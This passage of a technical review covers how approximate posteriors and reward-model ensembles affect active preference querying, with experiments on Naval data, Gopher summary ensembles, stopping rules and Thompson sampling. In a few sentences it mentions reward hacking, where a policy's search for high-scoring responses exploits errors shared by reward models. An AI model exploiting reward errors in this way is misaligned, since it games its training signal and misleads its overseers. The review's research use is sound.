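Even when a good approximation exists, training may not find it. The same researchers measured an overconfidence ratio, the reference standard deviation divided by the approximate one, at 300 points along the line joining the two clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Adding layers did not fix this. A prior favoring smaller weights reduced the overconfidence between the clusters but worsened the underconfidence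 at them.

To find out whether the optimiser was getting stuck, they started it at a good approximation. They trained two-layer networks to match the mean and variance of a reference posterior directly, then gradually replaced that target with each method's usual training objective. After another 100,000 steps on the usual objective alone, the extra uncertainty between the clusters was gone. Training had moved the networks away from a good approximation, so the objective is at least partly responsible. A plausible reason is that the variational objective compares distributions over weights, so an approximation can score better on it even if its predictions are further from the exact ones.

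Farquhar takes a more favourable view of mean-field inference in deep networks. His thesis argues that simple distributions over the weights can produce complex distributions over predictions once several layers multiply them together. In his experiments, a three-layer mean-field network showed significant uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. On large image-classification benchmarks, approximations with and without correlations between weights performed similarly. Responding to earlier work by Farquhar, Foong and colleagues pointed out that it judged approximations by classification performance and distances between weight distributions, whereas their own work compared predictions with those of the exact posterior. Comparing predictions seems more relevant to choosing queries, because an accurate classifier can still rank inputs poorly by uncertainty.

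### An experiment in which active selection did worse than chance

Foong and colleagues then used the approximations to select training data from the Naval dataset, a regression problem about ship propulsion with 11,934 points and 14 input features. Each run began with 5 random points and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the point with the highest predictive variance and then retraining from scratch. Since the noise level was the same everywhere, ranking points by variance is equivalent to ranking them by EIG under the Gaussian formula. They used the infinite-width Gaussian process as the reference because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would have taken too long to converge at every step.

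The table shows the root-mean-square error on held-out data, averaged over 20 random seeds. The outputs were scaled so that always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

| Method and selection | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
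| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, active selection cut the Gaussian process's error to a third, but it made the mean-field network's error about six times as large and the dropout network's about three times as large. On random data, the mean-field network's error was 0.15, close to the Gaussian process's 0.12. The mean-field network could therefore learn the task, and most of its error under active selection came from the points it chose.

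The deeper networks did less badly, but active selection clearly helped only dropout with three layers, by about 10%. Depth helped mean-field networks less than the closing gap between active and random selection suggests, because their results on random data got worse, from 0.15 with one layer to 0.32 with four.

The two approximations failed in different ways. The Naval points form clusters at various distances from the origin, with the inner clusters roughly between the outer ones. The single-layer mean-field network took no points from many clusters, including all those nearest the origin, and too many from the outer ones. By the end, it was most confident about inner clusters it had never sampled and least confident about outer clusters it had sampled heavily. This is the pattern to expect from Theorem 1.

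Dropout also missed many clusters, but it sometimes chose points near the origin. Its main problem was that its uncertainty didn't decrease where it had already collected data, so it kept sampling the same places. Foong and colleagues cite an observation by Osband and colleagues that may explain this. With a fixed dropout rate and regulariser, duplicating the data leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, and in linear models the uncertainty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

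The experiment shows that approximation can ruin active selection, but not how often it does. The researchers picked the dataset because they had already seen active learning with approximate networks fail on it. Most of the data's variation lies along a single direction, so points are unusually likely to fall between others. The reference is an infinite-width limit, while the networks had 50 units per layer, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between the models. This explanation is less likely for one and two layers, because the Gaussian process and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed closely on the two-cluster problem. The task was also regression with numerical answers, so the effect may differ in size for preference queries.

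### How much depends on the inference method

Other experiments also found that results change with the approximation, though most of them don't isolate the choice of questions. Pinsler and colleagues were surprised that EIG performed better in their image-classification tests than in earlier studies, and suggested that active learning is highly sensitive to the inference method. To check, they approximated the posterior over a network's last layer with both mean-field variational inference and dropout. Variational inference gave significantly better accuracy on three image datasets.

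This result doesn't contradict the Naval experiment. Mean-field inference did well here, but it covered only the last layer, on top of a large ordinary network that had learned useful features. The inference method also affected both the final classifier and the choice of images, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from choosing better images.

The training schedule can matter as much as the approximation. Rakesh and Jain (2021), in *Efficacy of Bayesian Neural Networks in Active Learning*, compared variational Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles of five networks. In one test, they continued training a large image network after each batch of new labels. The Bayesian network reached about 75% accuracy, dropout 67% and the ensemble 55%. When they retrained from scratch each time, the three methods did not differ distinctly. Rakesh and Jain attribute the ensemble's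 poor result to overfitting or to forgetting earlier data.

The Bayesian networks in that study were accurate but poorly calibrated: their stated probabilities did not match how often they were right. The ensembles had the best calibration before any correction. Calibration mostly concerns the overall level of confidence, so a badly calibrated posterior can still rank questions usefully. A system may also have the right confidence on average but fail to identify the particular questions on which it lacks information.

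The closest evidence on preferences comes from Zhou and Biyik, who found in simulated robot tasks that EIG helped more with some posteriors than with others. Their own method's lead might have come from using 100 posterior samples when the ensemble used only 5, but it still learned fastest when every method used 5. This result fits the two-weight example, because their method's Gaussian keeps the correlations among the parameter directions it covers, although the experiment did not test correlations separately. But when they trained robot policies on the reward models that each method had learned from actively chosen questions, the policies all performed about equally well.

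### Whether active learning can test a posterior

Farquhar found that judging posteriors by how well active learning works with them can be misleading. He compared dropout with Radial, a modified version of the independent-Gaussian approximation, on handwritten digits. Radial did slightly better under ordinary training. When he changed the training loss to correct for the system having selected its own data, dropout did better, although the correction did not directly improve either approximation. On images of clothing, Radial did better with both losses.

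He suggests a cleaner test, in which the model stays fixed and the system chooses which test points to label to estimate the model's error rate. The chosen labels then can't affect the model's training. Radial did better than dropout on both datasets in this test, though he notes that it may have problems of its own.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen methods on datasets in which several people had labelled each item. They used the repeated labels to estimate the true distribution of answers and then measure regret, the part of a model's error that comes from not knowing that distribution. The methods that best identified where regret was high were often not the best at active learning, and in some cases the top and bottom methods on one test swapped places on another.

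They attribute the disagreement to a difference in what each task measures. Regret concerns the error at one item, whereas the best item to label is the one that most reduces error across all items. When error is measured by log loss, exact EIG equals the expected regret at a query. So even a perfect ranking by EIG may not be the best one for improving predictions overall, and a poor active learning score doesn't prove that the posterior is bad.

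*probly* (2026), a software library with its own benchmark, reports that rules based on total uncertainty consistently beat rules that use only uncertainty about the model. Margin sampling, which picks items whose top two predicted answers are closest in probability and needs no posterior, did best. The suggested reason is that answers are noisiest near the boundary between classes, where labels are also useful.

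This conflicts with the argument for EIG's second term, which removes answer noise from the score. It also differs from Zhou and Biyik's result that EIG was more reliable than a rule based on the entropy of the predicted answer. However, the benchmark used classification datasets, while a preference pool can contain many near-ties, whose answers are mostly noise.

One could measure ranking error directly by scoring the same pool of preference queries under an approximate posterior and a near-exact one, then recording how much EIG the system loses by asking the query that the approximate posterior ranks highest. None of these studies did this for neural reward models. It would be feasible for small networks, since Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with one and two hidden layers, but they had difficulty getting it to converge on larger ones.

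## Ensembles of reward models that agree too readily

Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed what mean-field inference and dropout get wrong in small networks, but they are infeasible for a reward model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Developers of language models mostly use ensembles instead. An ensemble's members learn from much the same answers, often starting from the same pretrained network, so they may agree about questions that those answers don't settle.

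### How disagreement becomes a query score

To score a query, the system uses the K members of the ensemble in place of samples from the posterior. If member k gives a probability p_k that the person will pick A over B, the estimated EIG is

EIG_K = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σ h(p_k)

where p̄ is the average of the K probabilities. If every member gives the same probability, the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

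Some systems use simpler measures of disagreement. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used the variance of the p_k. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, also tried a vote score of v(1 − v), where v is the fraction of members that favour A. This score doesn't depend on how far apart the predictions are. Two members at 0.49 and 0.51 get the same vote score as two members at 0.1 and 0.9, but the EIG is 0.0003 bits in the first case and 0.53 in the second. With five members, the vote score can only be 0, 0.16 or 0.24, so many queries in a large pool are tied.

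Comparing the members' raw scores is riskier still, because a member can add any constant to all its scores for one prompt without changing its predictions. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair near zero.

### What a few members can register

With K members, the measured EIG can't exceed log K, because an answer can at most reveal which member is right. For each possible answer, the formula in effect takes the logarithm of the ratio between a member's probability and the ensemble's average. That average includes 1/K of the member's own probability, so the ratio is at most K and its logarithm is at most log K. The EIG averages these logarithms over members and answers, so it has the same limit.

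An ensemble of K reward models can register at most log₂ K bits of information, a limit that matters mainly when a system scores a batch of questions jointly. A single yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which two members are enough to register. Ten such questions could yield ten bits, but five members can register at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. Three questions can be enough to tell all five members apart, and every further question in the batch then appears to add no information. Retraining on the new answers produces a new set of members, so the limit applies to each batch separately.

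A small ensemble can also miss a possibility. If one region of the exact posterior holds 10% of the probability, five independent draws from that posterior will all miss it 59% of the time. With 42 draws, the chance falls to about 1%.

### Errors that all the members share

Adding members doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Member k's predicted score gap is the correct gap plus s plus d_k, where s is the members' average error and d_k is member k's deviation from that average. The deviations average to zero, so the variance among the members is the average of d_k², which doesn't depend on s. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the related point that, in training, the shared component shifts the ensemble's average, so a search for high-scoring responses can exploit it.

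Suppose five reward models have all learned to favour long summaries, and each assigns a 95% probability to the person picking the longer of two. The person actually picks the shorter one nine times out of ten. A few answers to this question would expose the error. But because the models agree, the question's expected information gain (EIG) is zero, the lowest possible score, and the query rule will rank almost every other question above it.

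### An ensemble that did no better than random questions

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested ensemble-based querying with a 417-million-parameter version of Gopher, DeepMind's language model. For each ensemble member, they replaced the final layer with a random one and then fine-tuned the whole network. Each comparison had an even chance of counting double or not at all, drawn separately for each member.

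The pool held 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People had already answered all of them, so the experimenters only had to reveal the answer to each comparison a rule selected. At each step, the rule selected one of 16 comparisons drawn at random, until it had 4,096. One rule selected the comparison with the greatest variance among ensemble members. Another chose a member at random and followed its highest predicted reward. A third selected the comparison with a prediction closest to 50:50, without using disagreement between members.

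Over five training seeds, none of the rules produced significantly more accurate reward models than random choice. The same was true after 1,024 comparisons and on a separate test set of news summaries. Gleave and Irving suspect that the 50:50 rule failed because it favoured comparisons on which people's own answers are noisy. That doesn't explain why the variance rule failed, since it should ignore noise that all the ensemble members predict.

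The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Picking the best of 16 candidates leaves much less choice than searching a whole pool, as in Zhou and Biyik's robot tasks. There was also little accuracy to gain. Even when trained on the full dataset, the same model agreed with the human labellers only 61.8% of the time (±3 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

### Testing the uncertainty with an oracle labeller

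A null result like this could come from bad uncertainty estimates, a bad query rule or an unhelpful pool. To examine the estimates alone, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human answers and used it as an oracle, treating its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew simulated answers from those probabilities and trained an ensemble on a subset of the data. Because they knew the oracle's probability for each choice, which is unknown for human answers, they could measure the ensemble's error on every comparison as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

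They then ranked the comparisons by disagreement and by error. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached 0.36 with 42. It also rose modestly with network size. Resampling the data for each member made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving call these estimates low quality, since they explain at most 13% of the variance in error. But even an exact posterior would not reach a rank correlation of 1, because it gives the expected size of an error, and the actual error on any one question is partly luck. If the errors were Gaussian and about two-thirds of the exact variances lay within a factor of 2.7 of the median, the rank correlation between exact variance and squared error would be only about 0.45. We don't know how much the exact variances differ in the summary data, so we can't say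 how far 0.36 falls short of what an exact posterior would score. The improvement from 3 members to 42 shows that small ensembles lose information that larger ones keep. Gleave and Irving guess that thousands of members might be enough.

### Calibration and knowledge of one's own errors

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but good calibration doesn't show where a model is wrong. Suppose a person picks the first option with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half. A reward model that predicts 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, because the first option wins 60% of the time overall, yet its prediction is off by 0.3 on every question. Five copies would agree completely, so every question would have an EIG of zero.

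The calibration test pools many questions, so errors in opposite directions cancel. It also checks only the total uncertainty in a prediction, not how much of that uncertainty an answer would remove.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows how successful training can produce this kind of agreement. In Young's example, a hidden coin flip determines whether the answer to a question is "yes" with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the training data contain no information about the coin. The question therefore has an EIG of 0.368 nats no matter how much of that data the system collects. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the problem. The EIG estimated from their disagreement was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000.

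Training had driven all the networks to predict 0.5, which has the lowest average loss. Young notes that such a predictor passes every calibration check. Samples from the exact posterior would have predicted 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The theorem behind this example applies to networks that learn across many repetitions of the whole problem, each with a new coin flip. A reward-model ensemble usually learns from one fixed dataset, where its members disagree for a different reason.

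### Did the shared pretrained model cause the failure?

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs less data because it stays close to that network, but this also keeps the members close to each other.

Another of Young's results suggests how this could happen. When a linear model with more weights than data points is trained by gradient descent until it fits noiseless data exactly, training changes only the combinations of weights that the data constrain. The ensemble's disagreement therefore comes from its random starting weights. If those weights have variance α² and the prior has variance τ², the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the exact variance for every query. This is a level error, so it doesn't change the ranking of queries. But if the members start with identical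 weights in some direction that the data don't constrain, their weights stay identical there, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty in that direction. Fine-tuning a deep network isn't linear, but members that initially differ only in their last layer have a similar problem.

Some later designs counteract this. For ensembles whose members share one frozen language model, *RewardUQ* uses a training penalty that keeps each member's own small network close to its random initial weights. This preserves differences between members during training, but those differences can only reflect uncertainty about how to use the frozen model's features.

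Eisenstein and colleagues tested how shared pretraining affects diversity. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time in both the summary and the dialogue task. Reward models also scored another model's top choices higher when that model came from the same pretraining run. So sharing a pretrained network makes ensemble members more alike, as Gleave and Irving had supposed.

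Separate pretraining didn't remove all the shared errors. Even the more diverse ensembles rewarded formulaic answers and, in one task, overlong summaries. Their members still had common sources of error because the five pretraining runs used the same corpus and all the members learned from the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues were studying how to stop language models from exploiting reward errors, and did not test whether the extra diversity leads to better questions.

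Fine-tuned ensemble members do not always agree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models fine-tuned from the same two-billion-parameter model predicted different score gaps for the same pairs of responses. Disagreement helps query selection when it occurs on the questions that members get wrong.

Increasing model size may also reduce disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that random forests, which average many decision trees, disagree less with each other as each forest gets more trees, and argues that something similar happens in large neural networks. But the larger networks in Gleave and Irving's test had slightly better rank correlations, so lower total disagreement doesn't necessarily make the ranking of questions worse.

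### The query rule and the pool as rival explanations

Gleave and Irving also considered whether their query rule was at fault. They thought it unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a similar variance rule had improved learning in about three-quarters of the robot and Atari tasks in a 2017 study by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Experiments by Shin and colleagues support this view. They trained small ensembles from scratch on five simulated control tasks, chosen because a good reward model made a clear difference, and the vote rule beat random questions on four of them. Those results are averages over only three seeds, and the tasks differ from summarisation in many ways besides pretraining.

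Zhao and Jun (2026) give more reason to suspect the query rule. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, they point out that common rules consider how uncertain a score gap is, but not whether the preferred option is in doubt. Suppose the plausible values of A's score minus B's run from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.2 to 0.3 for another. The first range is much wider, but A wins throughout it, while the winner of the second pair is unknown. A rule based on the variance of the predicted probabilities would also ask about the first pair, because its probabilities run from 0.73 to 0.99, while those for the second run only from 0.45 to 0.57. Gleave and Irving scored their reward models on picking the winner, which is the goal that Zhao and Jun's argument assumes, so even an ensemble with perfect uncertainty could have done poorly under Gleave and Irving's query rule.

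The remaining possibility is that all the questions in the pool were about equally informative, in which case no rule could beat random choice by much. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to seven billion parameters directly on comparisons between the models' own fresh responses, and found no consistent advantage from active selection. They favour a similar explanation, suggesting that such responses are already good training material, so a random sample is hard to improve on.

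The experiment by Oh and colleagues provides little evidence about ensembles, however, because its selection rule used a single model. The rule picked the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted score gap, which are the pairs whose winner the model predicts most confidently. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only this rule.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that a system trained on fewer than 20,000 human choices matched a conventional system trained on 200,000. Its reward model is an epistemic neural network, which has an added component that represents uncertainty about the reward, and the system uses that uncertainty to pick responses for comparison. But the system also updates the language model as answers arrive and adds a small positive amount to every training signal, and this comparison doesn't show how much each change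 contributed.

The oracle test remains the best evidence on what went wrong in 2022, because it involves neither a query rule nor a choice of questions. The uncertainty estimates were weak in this test, which may be enough to explain the null result, but the test can't rule out that a perfect ensemble would also have failed.

### Newer tests of disagreement

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reported a more favourable result from a similar test. It trained five preference models on chatbot responses, with answers from an artificial oracle, and sorted unseen comparisons into ten equal groups by the variance among the models. Accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the group with the least variance to 59.4% in the group with the most.

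This is easier to achieve than a high correlation in the 2022 test. When a prediction is near 50:50, a small difference between members' scores produces a large difference in their probabilities, and the predicted winner is also more likely to be wrong. Some of the trend may therefore reflect close calls that a single model could have flagged. The group with the most variance had an error rate of 40.6%, against 24.3% overall, but it contained only about one in six of all the mistakes. In the group with the least variance, the ensemble still got 8% of comparisons wrong, and a rule that queries the comparisons with the most disagreement first would reach those last.

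Disagreement between reward models seems most informative about quality when responses are unusual. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models with different seeds on answers from a "gold" reward model that stood in for the truth. The correlation between their disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses generated to provoke disagreement, even though the first reward model's scores were similar for both sets. Large disagreement can reveal a bad response that one model scores highly, but small differences in disagreement carry almost no information about quality. A query rule that selects from a pool of ordinary responses has to rely mostly on these small differences.

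Calibration doesn't help much in choosing between methods. RewardUQ found similar calibration for all the methods it compared, with average errors below 0.1 in the predicted probabilities. The size of the network and the model it started from mattered more than the method. RewardUQ measured calibration and how often confident predictions were right, but it did not use the uncertainty estimates to choose questions.

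### Filtering in a low-dimensional subspace

Zhou and Biyik avoid training several networks by tracking a distribution over one. They first train a small reward model on eight answered questions and save its weights at intervals along the way. A singular value decomposition finds the 200 directions in which those weights varied most. Every reward model under consideration then has weights

θ = θ* + Az

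where θ* is the end point of the initial training, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and z is a vector of 200 numbers with a Gaussian distribution. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean and covariance of z. It replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line near the current mean, which makes the update a matter of simple matrix algebra. The system can then draw as many reward models as it wants from the Gaussian, so the log K limit is no longer a practical problem.

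The straight-line approximation causes error because its slope contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the answer to a question. A surprising answer can therefore change the model's beliefs much less than Bayes' rule would. Zhou and Biyik recompute the line five times per answer, which should reduce this error.

In the calibration test, which covered one simulated robot task with three seeds, the filter had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. It came second to an ensemble with actively chosen questions on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

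The results on learning speed cover 12 tasks and 12 seeds. With questions chosen by EIG, the filter scored 0.05 higher than a five-member ensemble, a highly significant difference. But EIG raised the filter's score by only 0.01 over random questions (p = 0.077), compared with 0.12 for the ensemble. These averages imply that the filter with random questions did slightly better than the ensemble with chosen ones. A small gain from active selection therefore doesn't prove that a method's uncertainty estimates are bad, since a method that learns well from random questions has less left to gain.

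The filter's samples can still all share the same errors. Every sampled reward model is θ* plus some combination of the same 200 directions, so if the first eight answers led to a mistake that none of those directions can correct, all the samples will contain it. Zhou and Biyik tested the method on small networks and say it is unclear whether it would work for reward models the size of large language models.

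## Overconfidence that ends the questioning too soon

An overconfident posterior can cut learning short in two ways. A stopping rule may end the session early because no remaining question seems worth asking. Or the session may continue without any questions about what the system has wrong. The person answering can see an early stop, but the second failure is harder to notice because the answers keep coming and the dataset keeps growing.

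### How a narrow posterior triggers a stopping rule

Suppose a system is learning a single reward weight from numerical answers. The prior variance is 1, and each answer is the weight plus noise with variance 1. After n answers the exact posterior has variance 1/(1 + n), so the next question has an EIG of

EIG = ½ ln(1 + 1/(1 + n)) nats

The system stops when this falls below 0.02 nats, which happens once the variance drops below about 0.041.

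With the exact posterior, the system stops after 24 questions, when the variance is 1/25 and the standard deviation is 0.20. If an approximation understates the variance tenfold at every step, the system stops after two questions. The exact variance is then 1/3 and the exact standard deviation is 0.58, but the system computes a variance of 1/30, which is below the limit.

| Approximation | Questions asked | Standard deviation the system reports | Standard deviation of the exact posterior |
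|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact posterior) | 24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variance understated tenfold at every step | 2 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Variance understated tenfold at the start only | 15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Variance overstated twofold at every step | 49 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The stopping rule determines the reported standard deviation, so it is nearly the same in every row. A user who checks that figure at the end therefore can't tell a session of 24 questions from one that stopped 22 questions too soon.

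With only one thing to ask about, the system can't put its questions in the wrong order, so all the harm comes from the level error. Lowering the threshold to 0.002 nats would restore the 24 questions, but the designer would need to know that the variance was off by a factor of ten. If the variance were off by a factor of 25, the system would ask nothing. An error that affects only the starting variance does less damage, because the answers gradually outweigh it.

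### Stopping rules for preference questions

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, in the same units as its EIG, to represent things like the user's time. The robot asks the question with the highest EIG minus cost, and stops when that difference is negative for every question. They prove this is the optimal time to stop. The information from a series of questions is the sum of what each one adds, and a question adds no more, on average, after other answers than it would add now. So if no question is worth its cost now, no series of questions can be worth its total cost.

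This proof covers a series of questions fixed in advance, but a system that chooses each question based on the last answer can sometimes do better. Suppose a home-automation system knows that its user cares about either temperature or lighting, but not both. It can ask whether the user would rather have a thermostat or a dimmer switch, and 89% of the time the answer matches what the user cares about. It can also ask "warmer or cooler?" or "brighter or dimmer?" The user answers reliably about the thing that matters to them and at random about the other. At the start, each of the three questions has an EIG of 0.5 bits. If each costs 0.6 bits, the rule stops the questioning. But after the thermostat question, the follow-up about the user's chosen topic has an EIG of 0.89 bits, so the two questions together would provide 1.39 bits for a cost of 1.2. The rule can therefore stop too early even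 with an exact posterior.

An overconfident posterior makes early stopping more likely, because the rule compares the cost with the system's own estimate of EIG. Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users in four environments, with a cost that favoured pairs of outcomes that differ mainly in one feature. They used 100 simulated users to set the overall cost level, so that the robot would stop at about the point where its estimates were no longer getting closer to the true weights. On 100 new users, the robot stopped with a nearly optimal total of information gain minus cost. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a follow-up, reports the same result.

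Those tests provide little evidence about overconfidence. The tuning compensates for any level error that is the same for all users, and it requires the true weights, which nobody knows for real people. The total also consists of the quantities the stopping rule uses, so a robot that underestimated EIG could stop early and still score well.

*Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (2021) notes that most active learning methods stop at a fixed number of labels. It sorts the other stopping rules into three groups, based on accuracy, confidence and stability. Confidence-based rules are the most exposed to an overconfident posterior, because they stop when the model assigns high confidence to its predictions for unlabelled data. Stability-based rules, which stop when new data no longer change the model much, are also at risk if the system builds each posterior on the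 last one. A posterior that is too narrow changes little with each answer, so learning appears to have finished. Accuracy-based rules that check predictions against real answers are less exposed. *Efficient Biological Data Acquisition through Inference Set Design* (2024), whose stopping criterion depends on confidence, takes the unusual step of listing weak calibration as an assumption and testing whether it holds.

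### How often a confident stop is wrong

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, measured what happens when a stopping rule relies on a posterior that is too narrow. Their system looks for the best of several options by asking how many times better one is than another. After each answer, it adds up the posterior probabilities that each rival is better than the current leader by more than a set tolerance. It stops when the sum is at most 10% or when it reaches a cap on the number of questions.

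The width of the posterior depends partly on a prior guess about how noisy the answers are. Simulations tested this with a true noise level of 0.5 and a tolerance of 5%. With the recommended guess of 0.6, on a logarithmic scale, the chosen option fell short by more than the tolerance in 7.6% of the sessions ended by the stopping rule for 11 options, and in 9.5% for 15. With a guess of 0.3, the system stopped earlier and these rates rose to 17.1–17.7%, well above the nominal 10%.

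The system computed its posterior from an exact formula, so the fault lay in the prior, not in an approximation. But a posterior that is too narrow affects the stopping rule in the same way whatever the cause. This system also had some protection that others may lack, because it re-estimated the noise from inconsistencies among the answers and added up the probabilities, which overstates the risk when several rivals are close.

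Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also derived a guarantee that needs no posterior. If an option wins all its direct comparisons by a large enough margin, and the answers are consistent enough, it would also have ranked first had the system asked about every pair. But with 11 or more options, the guarantee applied to at most 0.2% of the options that won all their comparisons. Asking a fixed number of questions was more practical. When the fixed-budget version asked at least as many questions on average as the stopping rule, their success rates differed significantly in only 3 of 12 comparisons, all at the lowest noise level and all in favour of the stopping rule. In this setting, a designer who distrusts the posterior can fix the number of questions with little loss in success rate.

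Educational and medical testing has a similar problem. A computerised adaptive test chooses each item by how much it should reveal about the test-taker, using item properties, such as difficulty, estimated in an earlier study. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, point out that treating these estimates as exact makes the standard errors of the test scores too small. Adaptive selection can make this worse because it favours items whose informativeness the earlier study happened to overestimate. According to *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT) measuring health-related quality*, the danger grows as the test uses a smaller share of the available items, and allowing for it would probably have made the tests in that paper somewhat longer. Preference systems use a very small share of their query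 pools, so one that treats an estimated noise parameter β as exact could run the same risk.

### Thompson sampling, a rule that also seeks reward

The best-developed theory of how a system can keep making choices but miss what matters comes from bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward each time. Thompson sampling draws one set of values from the posterior in each round and picks the best arm under that draw. Unlike EIG, this rule seeks reward as well as information, so not all results about it apply to preference queries.

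Bandit researchers judge a rule by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm. Linear regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round stays constant. When regret is sublinear, that average shrinks towards zero. Thompson sampling with an exact posterior has sublinear regret under standard conditions.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, begin with a two-armed bandit. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior misleadingly puts these means at 0.1 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. The researchers compared the exact posterior with a wide approximation and a narrow one, whose standard deviations are 4.5 and 0.3 times the correct size. They computed both approximations from the exact posterior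 in every round, so errors didn't build up across rounds.

Averaged over 1,000 runs of 100 rounds each, both approximations had more regret than the exact posterior. The wide one kept picking arm 2 after the data had shown that arm 1 was better. The narrow one mostly picked arm 2 because it rarely tried arm 1.

Once the system has learned that arm 2's reward is about 0.5, it tries arm 1 only if the value it draws for arm 1 exceeds 0.5. Before the first try, the exact posterior for arm 1 has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a 21% chance per round. The narrow approximation reduces the standard deviation to 0.15 and the chance to 0.4%. At that rate, about two-thirds of runs would never try arm 1, the better arm, in 100 rounds.

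### Measuring the error in two directions

Phan and colleagues wanted to know whether a limit on the size of the approximation error would be enough to keep regret sublinear. They measured the error with the α-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between an exact posterior with density p and an approximation with density q:

D_α = (1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx) / (α(1 − α))

As α approaches 0 or 1, this becomes one of the two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Variational inference usually minimises the version at α = 0.

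With a low α, the measure mainly penalises an approximation for putting probability where the exact posterior has almost none, while with a high α it mainly penalises leaving out possibilities that the exact posterior includes. The table gives two examples, in nats.

| Error in the approximation | Divergence at α = 0 | Divergence at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a possibility that has a 10% exact probability | 0.105 | Infinite |
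| Gives 10% to a possibility that has an exact probability of one in a million | 1.06 | 0.105 |

Each measure is therefore lenient towards one kind of error, and Phan and colleagues used this leniency to prove two negative results.

### Exploring too much

Their Theorem 1 covers every α above 0. It assumes two arms, with arm 1 truly better, and a prior that gives arm 2 some chance of being better. For any limit on the error, however small, some approximation stays within the limit in every round but still picks arm 2 with at least a constant positive probability. This approximation moves a fixed share of the probability from "arm 1 is better" to "arm 2 is better". At α = 1, a limit of about 0.105 nats allows the system to pick the worse arm 10% of the time forever, even after the exact posterior probability that this arm is better has fallen close to zero, so regret grows linearly.

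*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) examines errors that shrink over time. In its counterexample, arm 1 gives an average reward of 1 and arm 2 gives 0. After n tries of arm 2, its approximate posterior is the exact posterior mixed with a false spike at 2, which has probability n^(−a). Whenever the system draws from the spike, it almost always picks the wrong arm. Regret over T rounds is then at least of order T^(1−a) for any a below 1, so the regret depends on how fast the error shrinks.

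If the probability of a wrong choice in round t is 1/√t, the system makes about 200 wrong choices in 10,000 rounds, compared with about 10 if the probability is 1/t. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that the error must shrink about as fast as 1/n for regret to grow only logarithmically, the best possible rate.

They then designed two samplers, based on a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo called Langevin dynamics, that achieve logarithmic regret. Each starts from the previous round's sample, so the number of sampling steps per round doesn't grow as data accumulate. The proofs require the log-likelihood to be concave in the parameters, which rules out posteriors with several separate peaks, such as those of neural reward models. The samplers also widen the posterior, because otherwise a few unlucky early rewards from the best arm could lead the system to hardly ever try it again.

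### Exploring too little

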